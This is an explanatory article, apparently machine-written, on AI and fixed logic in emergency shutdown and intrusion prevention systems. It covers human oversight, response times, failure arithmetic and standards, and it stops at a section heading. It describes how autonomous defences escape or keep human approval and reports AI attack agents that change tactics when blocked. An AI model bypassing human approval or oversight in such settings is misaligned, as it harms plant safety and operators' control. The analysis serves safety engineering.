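# AI that acts without human approval in emergency shutdown and intrusion prevention: cascading failures and accountability

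## What are these systems, and why do they act without a person?

Automatic protection is equipment or software that responds to a danger without waiting for human approval. Factories, power grids and computer networks all depend on it. In industry, the usual form is the emergency shutdown system, which brings equipment to a safe state when measurements cross a limit. In computer security, it is the intrusion prevention system (IPS), which detects a suspected attack and blocks it. An intrusion detection system only raises an alert and leaves the response to people.

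One of the simplest of these systems enforces a pressure limit on a vessel in a chemical plant. A sensor sends its reading to a controller, which closes the valve on the feed line if the pressure exceeds a stored limit. The operators learn of the shutdown from their screens after it has begun. The counterpart on a network is a filter between an office and the internet. Every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, has to pass through the filter. When a connection's traffic resembles a known attack, the filter drops the connection, and the employee who opened it sees at most a page that fails to load.

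Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as power plants, pipelines and waterworks, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. A trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection by a protective device. Containment means cutting off a suspected device, account or network segment from the rest of the system. A system acts alone when it acts without a person's prior approval, even if someone watches it or reviews the action afterwards.

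Automatic shutdown without human approval predates AI. Power companies have long used protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they sense a fault. On 9 November 1965, incorrect relay settings caused a heavily loaded 230-kilovolt line to disconnect. Other lines overloaded in turn, and the resulting blackout affected nearly 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Those relays acted on fixed settings, whereas some systems now use AI to decide whether to act.

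### Fixed logic, trained models and agents

At a water company, a system with fixed logic might lock any employee's account that copies more than a thousand files in an hour. Someone wrote that rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same input always produces the same result. Most emergency shutdown logic works this way.

Developers train a model on records of past traffic, and it learns to give each new event a score or a class, such as "attack" or "normal". If an account scores 0.93 and someone has set the threshold at 0.90, the software locks the account. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a research system built this way. The administrator picks one of six learning algorithms, from a decision tree to a small neural network, and chooses which features of the traffic the model will learn from. The prevention module then uses the model's classification to trigger a countermeasure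 in the network. The model learns to recognize attacks from examples rather than a written definition, but an ordinary rule still determines that traffic classed as an attack is blocked.

An AI agent, by contrast, could look up who owns the account, pull the login records, check whether the same laptop has contacted other machines, and then choose between locking the account, isolating the laptop and asking a person. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), classical monitoring compares alerts with fixed thresholds, whereas an agent keeps context across events, widens its search to related users and machines, and can start containment in near real time. The survey grades AI systems from 0, a single answer to a single request, to 4, continuous planning, action and learning. It rates the security risk as rising with each step because behaviour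 becomes harder to predict and audit.

Some commercial products do not fit neatly into one class. As Microsoft describes it, one function of its Defender software chooses an action in a way that resembles an agent but carries it out through fixed logic. The function correlates alerts using what Microsoft calls AI-driven analysis, selects the response most likely to contain the attack, and then isolates the device by running the same set procedure that a human analyst would start by hand.

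The term "AI" can be confusing here because some definitions are broader than others. The most detailed official text on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It uses a definition from US law that also covers systems that do not learn, including the ladder logic of industrial controllers and a class of safety instrumented systems, the process industries' term for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. By that definition, AI has been shutting down plants for a long time. The agencies nonetheless concentrate on machine learning, large language models and agents, on the ground that these raise more complex safety and security questions. That narrower sense is the useful one for asking what has changed.

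### Approving, watching and reviewing

How a system makes decisions doesn't determine how much say a person has in them. An old relay with fixed logic may allow no human intervention, while a complex agent may need a person's approval before every step.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe ways to arrange human oversight of autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person supervises and can interrupt, override or take back control. With a human out of the loop, it runs without routine intervention, within safety limits and fallbacks set by its designers, and any human review comes afterwards. They add a "human in command", who takes no part in individual decisions but sets the goals, limits and conditions for escalation. They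 consider the distinction between approval and supervision crucial, because only approval makes the person part of the decision. A system that acts without approval may therefore still have a human supervisor, but it does not always have one.

British chemical plants provide an example of human approval in practice. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers protective functions in which a sensor sounds an alarm and an operator takes the action that prevents the accident. The sensor and the valve may be the same as in an automatic trip, but the operator replaces the controller's logic.

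Supervision is harder to define, because it matters only if the action lasts long enough for a person to interrupt it. Designers also don't always want people to be able to interrupt. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects plants to be designed so that operators can start safety functions themselves but cannot cancel a correct safety action once it is under way, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024).

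The Microsoft software acts first and leaves its users to review the action afterwards. At QNET, a direct-selling company, it isolated a compromised computer without any action from the security staff. The analyst who took up the incident found the machine already cut off and a log of each step. Such isolation is temporary, and staff can release a device by hand. According to Microsoft's documentation, it applies only to devices involved in the incident.

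### How much time there is

The standard reason for leaving people out is that they are too slow. Whether they are depends on both the time available before harm occurs and the time the protective system itself needs. Discussions of "machine speed" often confuse the two.

Process engineers call the available time the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a division:

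process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm point) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. The column normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. The alarm and trip point is 0.9 bar and the design limit is 5.3 bar, which leaves a margin of 4.4 bar. For an operator to have 20 minutes to respond, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute on average. When they simulated the closure of the valve at the top of the column, the pressure rose much faster. An overheating compressor and liquid draining from the bottom of the column also left too little time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm, and all three cases fell well short of that. Akintoye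 and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in these cases.

The 20 to 30 minutes has to cover detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. Understanding and deciding take most of the time. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time between the alarm and the moment when action becomes necessary, so it is the time allowed, not a measurement of how quickly people work. The nuclear industry uses a similar figure. ONR expects automatic initiation for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and cites International Atomic Energy Agency guidance in which the minimum may be 30 minutes for an action in the control room and 60 for one out in the plant. ONR's reason is that power reactors are complex and diagnosis may not be straightforward, and it allows operators of simpler facilities to argue for a different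 figure.

A process trip can take less than a minute. An article in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* analyzes the loss of cooling spray water in a refinery. The temperature climbs quickly to a trip point of 400 °C, and the system must then isolate the line before the pipe wall at the edge of the unit reaches 280 °C. The article estimates that the complete response takes 15 to 60 seconds. It also separates the time between the initial fault and the trip point from the time between the trip point and the failure, and a safety function can use only the second period.

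Electrical faults leave even less time for a person to act. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* reports a fault on a 109-mile, 345-kilovolt line in New Mexico. The relay at one end reached its decision in 1.56 milliseconds by comparing the electrical waves that the fault sent along the line. The fault cleared after 24.36 milliseconds, and the circuit breaker took nearly all of the remaining time to open. This relay was new and unusually fast; a conventional one typically needs about one cycle of the alternating current, roughly 17 milliseconds in North America. Both kinds use fixed calculations rather than a learned model.

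An inline network filter must decide quickly because traffic waits while it does. Learned models can be very fast at this if they are small. O'Cuill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FSNIC*, built one into the circuitry of a network card and measured 6 nanoseconds for the model's calculation. That figure excludes gathering the features the model uses, which can take much longer. In *DeepWeave* (2026), a comparison of learned detectors in software, assembling packets into flows (all the packets of one connection) took about 332 microseconds per flow and dominated the processing time of every detector that works on flows. Kitsune, an older design with an ensemble of 19 small neural networks, needed 418.8 microseconds per packet for preparation and 377.4 for the model. A filter that processed packets one at a time at that rate could pass about 1,250 a second, far too few for a busy line.

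Most rows in the table give the time a system took or needs, but the two rows for operators give the time that designers allow.

| Protective action | Time | What decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip on a high-voltage line | 1.56 ms for the relay; 24.36 ms until the fault cleared | Fixed logic | T&D World |
| Packet inspection in network hardware | 6 ns, model's calculation only | Trained model (prototype) | O'Cuill and colleagues |
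| Packet inspection in software (Kitsune) | About 0.8 ms per packet | Trained model | *DeepWeave* |
| Process trip in a refinery | 15–60 s (estimate) | Fixed logic | PTQ |
| Isolation of one computer | 128 s from first alert (one case) | AI-driven correlation, then a set procedure | Microsoft |
| Operator's answer to a safety alarm | 20–30 min minimum | A person | Akintoye and Harrow |
| Operator action at a nuclear plant | 30 min in the control room, 60 min in the field | A person | ONR |

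### Does speed justify acting alone?

Speed is a good reason for relays, packet filters and most process trips to act without human approval. Nobody can approve an action that has to finish within milliseconds, and an operator can't diagnose a refinery fault in a minute. Engineers automated these actions long ago, mostly with fixed logic.

Plants also automate for reliability, because people make mistakes even when they have time. The safety consultancy exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) lists a representative value of 90% for the chance that a trained operator responds successfully, given clear indications, more than 20 minutes and no other distraction from the process. One failure in ten is a poor record for the last barrier before an explosion. ONR likewise regards automatic initiation as normally more reliable than human action. But automatic systems are also dangerous when they fail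 to act. Akintoye and Harrow describe such a failure in conventional equipment, without AI, at the Buncefield oil depot in England. A level sensor failed, so no alarm reached the operator. The independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

Containment on a computer network is the disputed case. Vendors and journalists most often quote breakout time, the time an intruder needs to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that sells automated protection and so has an interest in the answer, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access. CrowdStrike's average was 1 hour and 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report, so breakout time has fallen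 steeply, at least among the intrusions the company sees.

No human approval could arrive in time to stop a breakout as fast as the 27-second extreme, but the Microsoft software in the QNET case would have been too slow as well. There the first alert came at 09:23:20, the decision to isolate at 09:25:02, the start of the procedure at 09:25:16 and its completion at 09:25:28. Reaching the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds. Microsoft's timeline also shows that the user opened the malicious file some time before 09:22, more than 80 seconds before the first alert. Microsoft reports elsewhere that its automatic disruption halts ransomware in three minutes on average. Two or three minutes is ample against the average breakout of 29 minutes, which would also leave time for an analyst on duty to review the evidence and approve the isolation.

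By the autumn of 2026 CrowdStrike had begun to abandon breakout time as a measure. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, reports that the company's president, Michael Sentonas, told a conference "There's no gap left to measure", because attackers now use AI agents. According to Adam Meyers, another CrowdStrike executive, a human intruder issues dozens of commands an hour and an agent issues about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In one case in the same article, an agent attacking an Argentine healthcare organisation changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it, then needed a further 17 minutes to extract five password hashes from a central server. In another, an agent that Amazon caught in a decoy system in July completed its attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, found that the fastest attacks it investigated took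 72 minutes from first access to data theft. These times still leave a gap, but it is so short that a defender must already be at the desk when the alert arrives.

Often nobody is available to respond to an intrusion. In September 2026, AI agents ran most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes on average, took 19 hours to mount its first response and needed another nine to contain the intruders. The case is extreme because the volunteers had to assemble in person. Still, a person who needed five minutes to approve a containment step would have added almost nothing to those 28 hours, which the institute spent finding people and making a plan. Much of the argument for letting software contain an intrusion by itself is therefore about staffing, and it is strongest for small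 organisations and for nights and weekends.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the argument from speed more thoroughly. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that automated attacks are as old as public awareness of computer viruses. In 1988, the Morris worm reached a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm found almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, and Hutchins argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't need AI.

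This history is hard to dispute, and the vendors partly agree. Meyers told Columbus that the agents use known techniques at greater volume. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, quotes Microsoft's annual threat report, which finds that AI has shortened data theft and movement between machines from days to minutes but has brought no new methods of attack. However, the worm comparison misses the ability of AI agents to change tactics during an attack. A conventional worm has only the methods its author wrote into it and cannot devise another once defenders have closed those holes. In the Argentine campaign, one AI agent chose each task for another to carry out, and the attack changed tactics when the defences blocked it. A fixed rule that blocks a known pattern is weaker against such an attacker, which is a better reason than speed to use a learned or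 agentic defence.

The speed argument supports less than its advocates suggest. It justifies automatic action when time is short, which fixed logic has provided for decades, but it does not show that an AI has to make the decision. In containment, the harm a mistake would cause also matters. Isolating one office laptop for an hour does little damage and is easy to undo, so waiting for approval gains little. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve full automation for routine operation and for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. They want a person's approval before a system restores or reconfigures a service, because an error there may cause major physical harm.

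### Where AI sits in a plant today

CISA and its partners address how much of this automatic action in industry comes from AI. Their table lists uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts an industrial site's equipment into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top. The last column below is an interpretation of how close each use comes to acting alone.

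| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI in the guidance | Nearness to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | The devices supply data for training models or for spotting deviations | Source of data only |
| 1 | Local controllers | Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads and maintain a known safe state | Can affect the process directly |
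| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Advice |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data storage | Models predict maintenance needs and offer recommendations | Advice |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models improve workflows; AI analyses office and plant data for anomalies and threats | Mostly advice, with some automatic defence |

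CISA and its partners list established and potential uses together and give no count of installations, so the table shows where AI is or might be used, not how common it is. Predictive models belong mainly to levels 0 to 3 and language models to the business levels, and most of the entries end with a person who reads an alert or a recommendation. Level 1 is the exception among the plant's own levels, and the agencies mention only "some" controllers there. Timing is one obstacle because AI systems may not meet the strict time limits of OT, which matters most when the AI takes an active part in control. Trust is another, and the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments.

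Research has gone further than practice. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025), a survey, describes a decision tree inside a network switch that detects attacks on DNP3, a protocol that electricity companies use to communicate with remote equipment. It reached 99% accuracy in less than a microsecond, about 17,000 times faster than the same kind of detection in separate control software. The need for speed therefore rules out only large learned models in a plant. However, this result covers only detecting an attack on a grid controller, which is much safer than cutting the controller off.

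AI already acts without human approval at the business levels, 4 and 5. The guidance lists autonomous defence of both office and plant systems among its examples for these levels. Customers already use Microsoft's automatic isolation, although it covers only workstations enrolled in Defender. Those may include a workstation that an engineer uses to supervise a pump.

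## How does an emergency shutdown system decide, and where does AI come in?

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides each protective function of an emergency shutdown system into three parts: sensors that measure the process, a logic solver that applies the rule, and final elements, usually valves, that carry out the shutdown. The logic solver is a programmable controller made for safety work. AI has been used mostly around this chain and rarely inside it, mainly because of how engineers calculate the chance that the chain will fail.

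### From sensor to valve

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a typical function with fixed logic. Pipework that can withstand 139 bar feeds pipework that can withstand only 48 bar, and a control valve keeps the pressure down on the weaker side. If that valve sticks open, the pressure on the weaker side rises. Three transmitters measure it and send their readings to one logic solver, which compares each reading with 48 bar. The solver trips only when two of the three readings reach that limit, and it then releases two shutdown valves that it normally holds open. The valves sit one behind the other in the same pipe, so the flow stops if either of them closes.

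Designers usually make a loss of power have the same effect as a trip, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. A power failure therefore cannot leave the plant unprotected, but it can shut down a plant that is operating normally.

The ordinary pressure controller has no part in this chain. High pressure often means that ordinary control has already failed, and if the controller and the trip read the same transmitter, one stuck reading could open the control valve and blind the trip. The separation also matters for the arithmetic. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the usual calculation for a series of protective layers:

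accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose the control valve sticks open once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic trip fails one time in a thousand. Multiplying these figures, the weaker pipe is exposed to the full pressure about once in 100,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. If the alarm and the trip share a transmitter, they count as only one layer when that transmitter fails.

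### Safety integrity levels

The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a protective function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, ties each level to a number. For a function that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the number is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when a danger arises. For a function that works continuously, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Copenhagen metro, where speed control is at level 4 and door control at level 3.

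| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. It also brings stricter rules for engineering, operation and maintenance, so meeting the numerical target is not enough to achieve it.

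### Voting, and what a shared model does to it

Engineers raise reliability by installing several channels, each consisting of a transmitter and its path to the voting logic, and setting how many must signal a trip before the plant shuts down. With one out of one (1oo1), the single channel can trip the plant. With one out of two (1oo2), either channel can trip it, and with two out of three (2oo3), any two can.

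Take a channel that suffers one dangerous failure per million hours, of a kind that nobody notices until the yearly test. Call the failure rate λ and the 8,760 hours between tests T. On average such a failure occurs halfway through the year and leaves the channel dead for the other half, so the probability of failure on demand is

λT ÷ 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

That is within level 2. A two-out-of-three group fails only when two channels are dead at once. For any one pair the chance averages (λT)² ÷ 3 over the year, and three channels make three pairs, so the result is

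(λT)² ≈ 0.000077

This would reach level 4 if the channels really failed independently. They seldom do. The same frost can block all three sensing lines, or the same technician can miscalibrate all three transmitters. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write β for the share of failures that strike every channel together. With β at 5%, Ye's formula gives

((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00007 + 0.00022 ≈ 0.00029

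The group is now at level 3, and the 5% of failures with a shared cause account for about three quarters of its total probability of failure. The choice of formula matters less than the choice of β. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) counts the shared term twice for this arrangement, which gives about 0.0005, still level 3. For conventional equipment, engineers can estimate β from operating records, as *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) does for particular types of equipment. Estimating β for trained models would require similar records of models in safety functions, and few safety functions use them.

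When a copy of one trained model replaces the fixed comparison in each channel, the three copies receive nearly the same readings, so they make the same mistakes. If those mistakes make up the whole failure rate, β becomes 1, the first term disappears and the second returns to 0.0044. Voting still protects the plant against a broken transmitter, but it gives almost no protection against the model's own errors. In Ye's layout, three transmitters feed a single logic solver, so no other channel could outvote a model placed there.

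Even 0.0044 may be too low for the model. The formula assumes that failures occur at random and that the yearly test finds them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying such hardware methods to software and learned models, because these fail systematically. A model that misreads a slow pressure rise in cold weather will misread it every time, and the yearly test won't reveal the fault unless it includes that case. If the model misses 1% of real dangers, it contributes 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand, however many copies vote and however often technicians test the transmitters.

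### Trips without danger

A shutdown system can also trip when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip. Two channels that can each trip the plant alone are twice as likely to do so by mistake as a single channel. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, conclude that the safer such an arrangement is against missed dangers, the more prone it is to false trips. Requiring two out of three channels to agree is a compromise, because one faulty channel can neither trip the plant by itself nor stop the other two from tripping it.

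The table applies Ye's formulas to the example above. It assumes that each channel also produces one false signal per million hours (λₛ), that repair takes 24 hours (R) and that 5% of failures of each kind have a shared cause. In the last row, all failures have a shared cause.

| Scheme | Failure on demand | Spurious trip rate | One spurious trip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0044 | λₛ | 114 years |
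| 1oo2 | 0.00024 | 2λₛ | 57 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0088 | 2(1 − β)²λₛ²R + βλₛ | about 2,300 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00029 | 6(1 − β)²λₛ²R + βλₛ | about 2,300 years |
| 2oo3, one shared model | 0.0044 | λₛ | 114 years |

If a single-channel function of this kind trips falsely about once in a hundred years, a plant with 200 of them would have nearly two false trips a year. With two-out-of-three voting, the plant would have about one every 11 years.

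These rates cover equipment failures. Lundteigen and Rausand also describe false demands, in which working equipment responds to something that isn't an emergency. For example, a detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire or respond to a real flame from a welder. Voting helps little if all the detectors receive the same reflection. A learned model's false positives belong in this category because the model can produce them without malfunctioning.

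Under IEC 61508, a spurious trip is a safe failure because it leaves the equipment in its safe state. This reasoning holds for the pipe in Ye's example but not for every plant. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a separator, a vessel that splits the flow from an oil well into its components. If its outlet valve closes by mistake while the well keeps flowing, the spurious trip creates the hazard. Shutting down a cooling-water pump or a generator protects that machine but cuts off water or power to everything that depends on it.

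The restart is dangerous too. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry body's finding that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than in normal operation. Sudden stops and starts also strain the equipment. Ye adds that operators who see too many false trips gradually lose trust in the shutdown function and may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

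### Where AI has entered

Much of the AI used around shutdown systems never handles a live signal. Myklebust and colleagues see uses for assistants that compare a new hazard analysis with past ones, classify recorded failures, or turn the safety specification into a form that other software can read. Engineers use that specification to record what each function must do, including its trip limit, so an assistant could flag a limit that conflicts with an earlier assumption and leave the engineer to set the value. AI is also used closer to the equipment, in condition monitoring. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, cite neural networks that predict when track circuits and the motors that move railway points will need maintenance. They write that railways currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it.

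AI can also warn operators before a shutdown system trips. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a forecasting system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen, where a leak can collect in the closed space around the tank connections. A conventional shutdown system, without AI, closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn, about 4% of the air. The sensors measure only the present concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. In the forecasting system, seven small neural networks first estimate the leak rate from ten seconds of readings by 29 sensors. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The display may show a recommendation to slow the filling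 or increase ventilation, but the operator decides whether to follow it.

Flehmig and colleagues had no data from ships and used 22 experiments and 10 simulations in which hydrogen escaped into an open-ended channel 5.8 metres long. The forecast concentration was wrong by 1.8 percentage points on average when the model received the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points when it estimated the rate itself. They compare the first error with the sensors' precision of one point, which makes it look small, but it is large relative to a shutdown limit of 4%, because a forecast of 2% could mean a harmless trace or a flammable mixture. The 95% intervals were cautious, since they contained 99% of the readings, but they were 12.8 points wide on average, in a dataset where readings reached 31%. Such a forecast may be a good enough reason to start a fan, but it could not replace the sensor that closes the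 valve, and its designers do not suggest that it should.

In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) tested machine-learned rules that people can read on the reaction that makes ethylene oxide, a flammable gas. Detailed records of real failures are scarce, so they simulated each fault 125 times and had the software learn rules from readings taken seconds after the fault began. On six faults that no single sensor reveals directly, the rules scored 0.92 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five conventional methods, including a neural network, scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on the same readings. When every method could use all 25 monitored variables, including some that real plants seldom measure, three of the conventional methods scored 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the rules.

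The rules also have an advantage that the scores don't measure, which is that engineers can read them and spot flaws. One rule diagnoses a stuck cooling-water valve when a temperature lies between 165 and 166 °C. An engineer can see that this range probably fits the simulation too closely to trust in a plant, whereas the same flaw in a neural network would be hard to find. Here too, the proposed use is to advise operators, and the simulations never included two faults at once.

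The closest example of a learned trip in this research is a neural network that helps protect a fusion experiment. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) describes the network, which runs on a programmable chip at DIII-D, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. It classifies the state of the plasma and detects early signs of an outburst at its edge, with a delay measured in microseconds. The plasma control system uses the network's output to adjust the machine and avoid a sudden loss of the plasma. Like the small models that inspect network traffic, the network is fast enough for the job, but its speed doesn't show that it meets the integrity levels, which concern how often a function fails.

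### What the standards say

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its part on software recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Another part, however, suggests that AI could support supervision in diverse channels, meaning channels that work in different ways. In practice, the standard has been close to a ban on AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that safety-critical systems that comply with it normally contain none.

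ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, was the two international standards bodies' first attempt to fill the gap. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its main tool is a scale of usage levels that sorts AI by its influence on the safety function. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
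|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions | A model decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making decisions | A model diagnoses faulty transmitters |
| B1 and B2 | Only in developing the safety system | An assistant helps to write the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A warning leads operators to cut the feed before a trip |
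| D | Outside the safety function and walled off from it | A model analyses copies of old readings |

The technical report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing standards, class II only in part, and class III not at all. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D because its faults cannot disturb the shutdown system. That level may be too lenient, since the technical report's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and the forecaster is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer.

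A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's proposal for its second part describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as requirements to be used alongside existing safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. A company that wants to put a learned model inside a shutdown function today therefore has guidance to consult but no finished standard for doing so.

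### Why test accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report a model's quality as its accuracy on test data. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the typical aim at 80 to 99% and consider it far short of what the integrity levels require. The two are hard to compare because accuracy is measured per classification, while the integrity levels are defined per hour or per demand. A model that classifies the state of a plant every second makes 3,600 classifications an hour. To stay at one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between levels 1 and 2, it could make only one dangerous error in 3.6 billion classifications.

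For a shutdown function, the relevant figure is the share of real dangers the model misses, which only tests containing real dangers can measure. If a function misses a fraction p of them, it will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1, the limit for level 1, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. Level 2 takes about 300 and level 3 about 3,000. The hydrogen dataset contains some 182,000 readings, but they come from 32 tests, only 26 of them distinct. Even if none of those 26 had been used in training, passing them all would fall just short of supporting level 1.

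Operating experience also accumulates slowly. If each plant meets a real demand once in ten years, 3,000 demands take 30,000 plant-years. Retraining the model also changes what is being tested. Simulation can generate enough cases, but it can't ensure that they resemble the dangers a plant will meet. Flehmig and colleagues write that the low failure rates safety systems need "remain unachievable for data-driven models", and that training metrics cannot replace evidence from operation.

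Testing cannot establish such rates for complex conventional software either, so the argument is weaker as a case against AI in particular. Engineers accept conventional software largely because of how they specify, restrict and review it. Testing would reveal little about a rule that compares three pressures with 48 bar. A neural network can be checked only against examples, because it has no such specification. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that AI will need alternative safety arguments because its methods differ so much from those the standards recommend. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify learned subsystems for safety-critical use.

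### A model that may add a trip but never veto one

Engineers can sidestep much of this problem by the way they connect the model. They keep the fixed logic complete and let the model trip the plant as well:

shutdown = fixed logic trips OR model trips

If the model recognises a danger early, the plant gains time. If it misses the danger, the fixed logic still acts at its own limit, with the same 0.00029 chance of failure as before. The engineers do not count any risk reduction from the model in the safety calculation, so they do not have to prove its failure rate. This arrangement fits usage level C, which covers AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The model must be separate from the fixed logic, so it should read copies of the signals, as in the hydrogen design, and have no means of changing the trip limits.

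Giving the model a veto would undo this protection. Operators might well want one, since a model could learn to tell a welder's flame from a fire and prevent a needless shutdown. But the plant would then shut down only if the fixed logic tripped and the model didn't block it, so their chances of failure would add together. If the model wrongly blocked 1% of real trips, the probability of failure on demand would rise from 0.00029 to about 0.0103, and the function would drop from safety integrity level 3 to level 1.

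Myklebust and colleagues describe an architecture, adapted from TR 5469, in which the model itself makes the decision. Limiting logic restricts its output to a safe range, and a monitor switches to a simpler backup when the output leaves that range. They expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases. The design is weakest when the model misses a danger, because "no trip needed" is a normal output and may not trigger the monitor.

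The add-only design causes more false trips. A model that checks the plant once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly detects danger in one check out of 100,000, it shuts the plant down unnecessarily about five times a year, compared with once in 2,300 years for the three voting transmitters. Each false trip leads to a restart, which is itself risky, so a model that can only add trips can still make a plant more dangerous. The same calculation applies to intrusion prevention, which involves far more events.

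Designers can reduce that cost by limiting the model to milder actions, such as slowing the feed or starting the ventilation, and reserving full shutdown for the fixed logic. They should also give the model's trip its own bypass switch, because operators who tire of its false alarms will eventually turn it off, and the fixed trip must stay in service when they do.

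## How does an intrusion prevention system decide to block or isolate?

An intrusion prevention system collects records of activity, matches them against known attacks, scores how far they depart from normal, combines the results and chooses an action. Fixed rules can carry out every step, but learned models now do much of the scoring and combining, and in experiments AI agents also choose the action. As with a learned model that triggers emergency shutdowns in a plant, harmless events far outnumber real dangers, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms a day.

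### From events to a verdict

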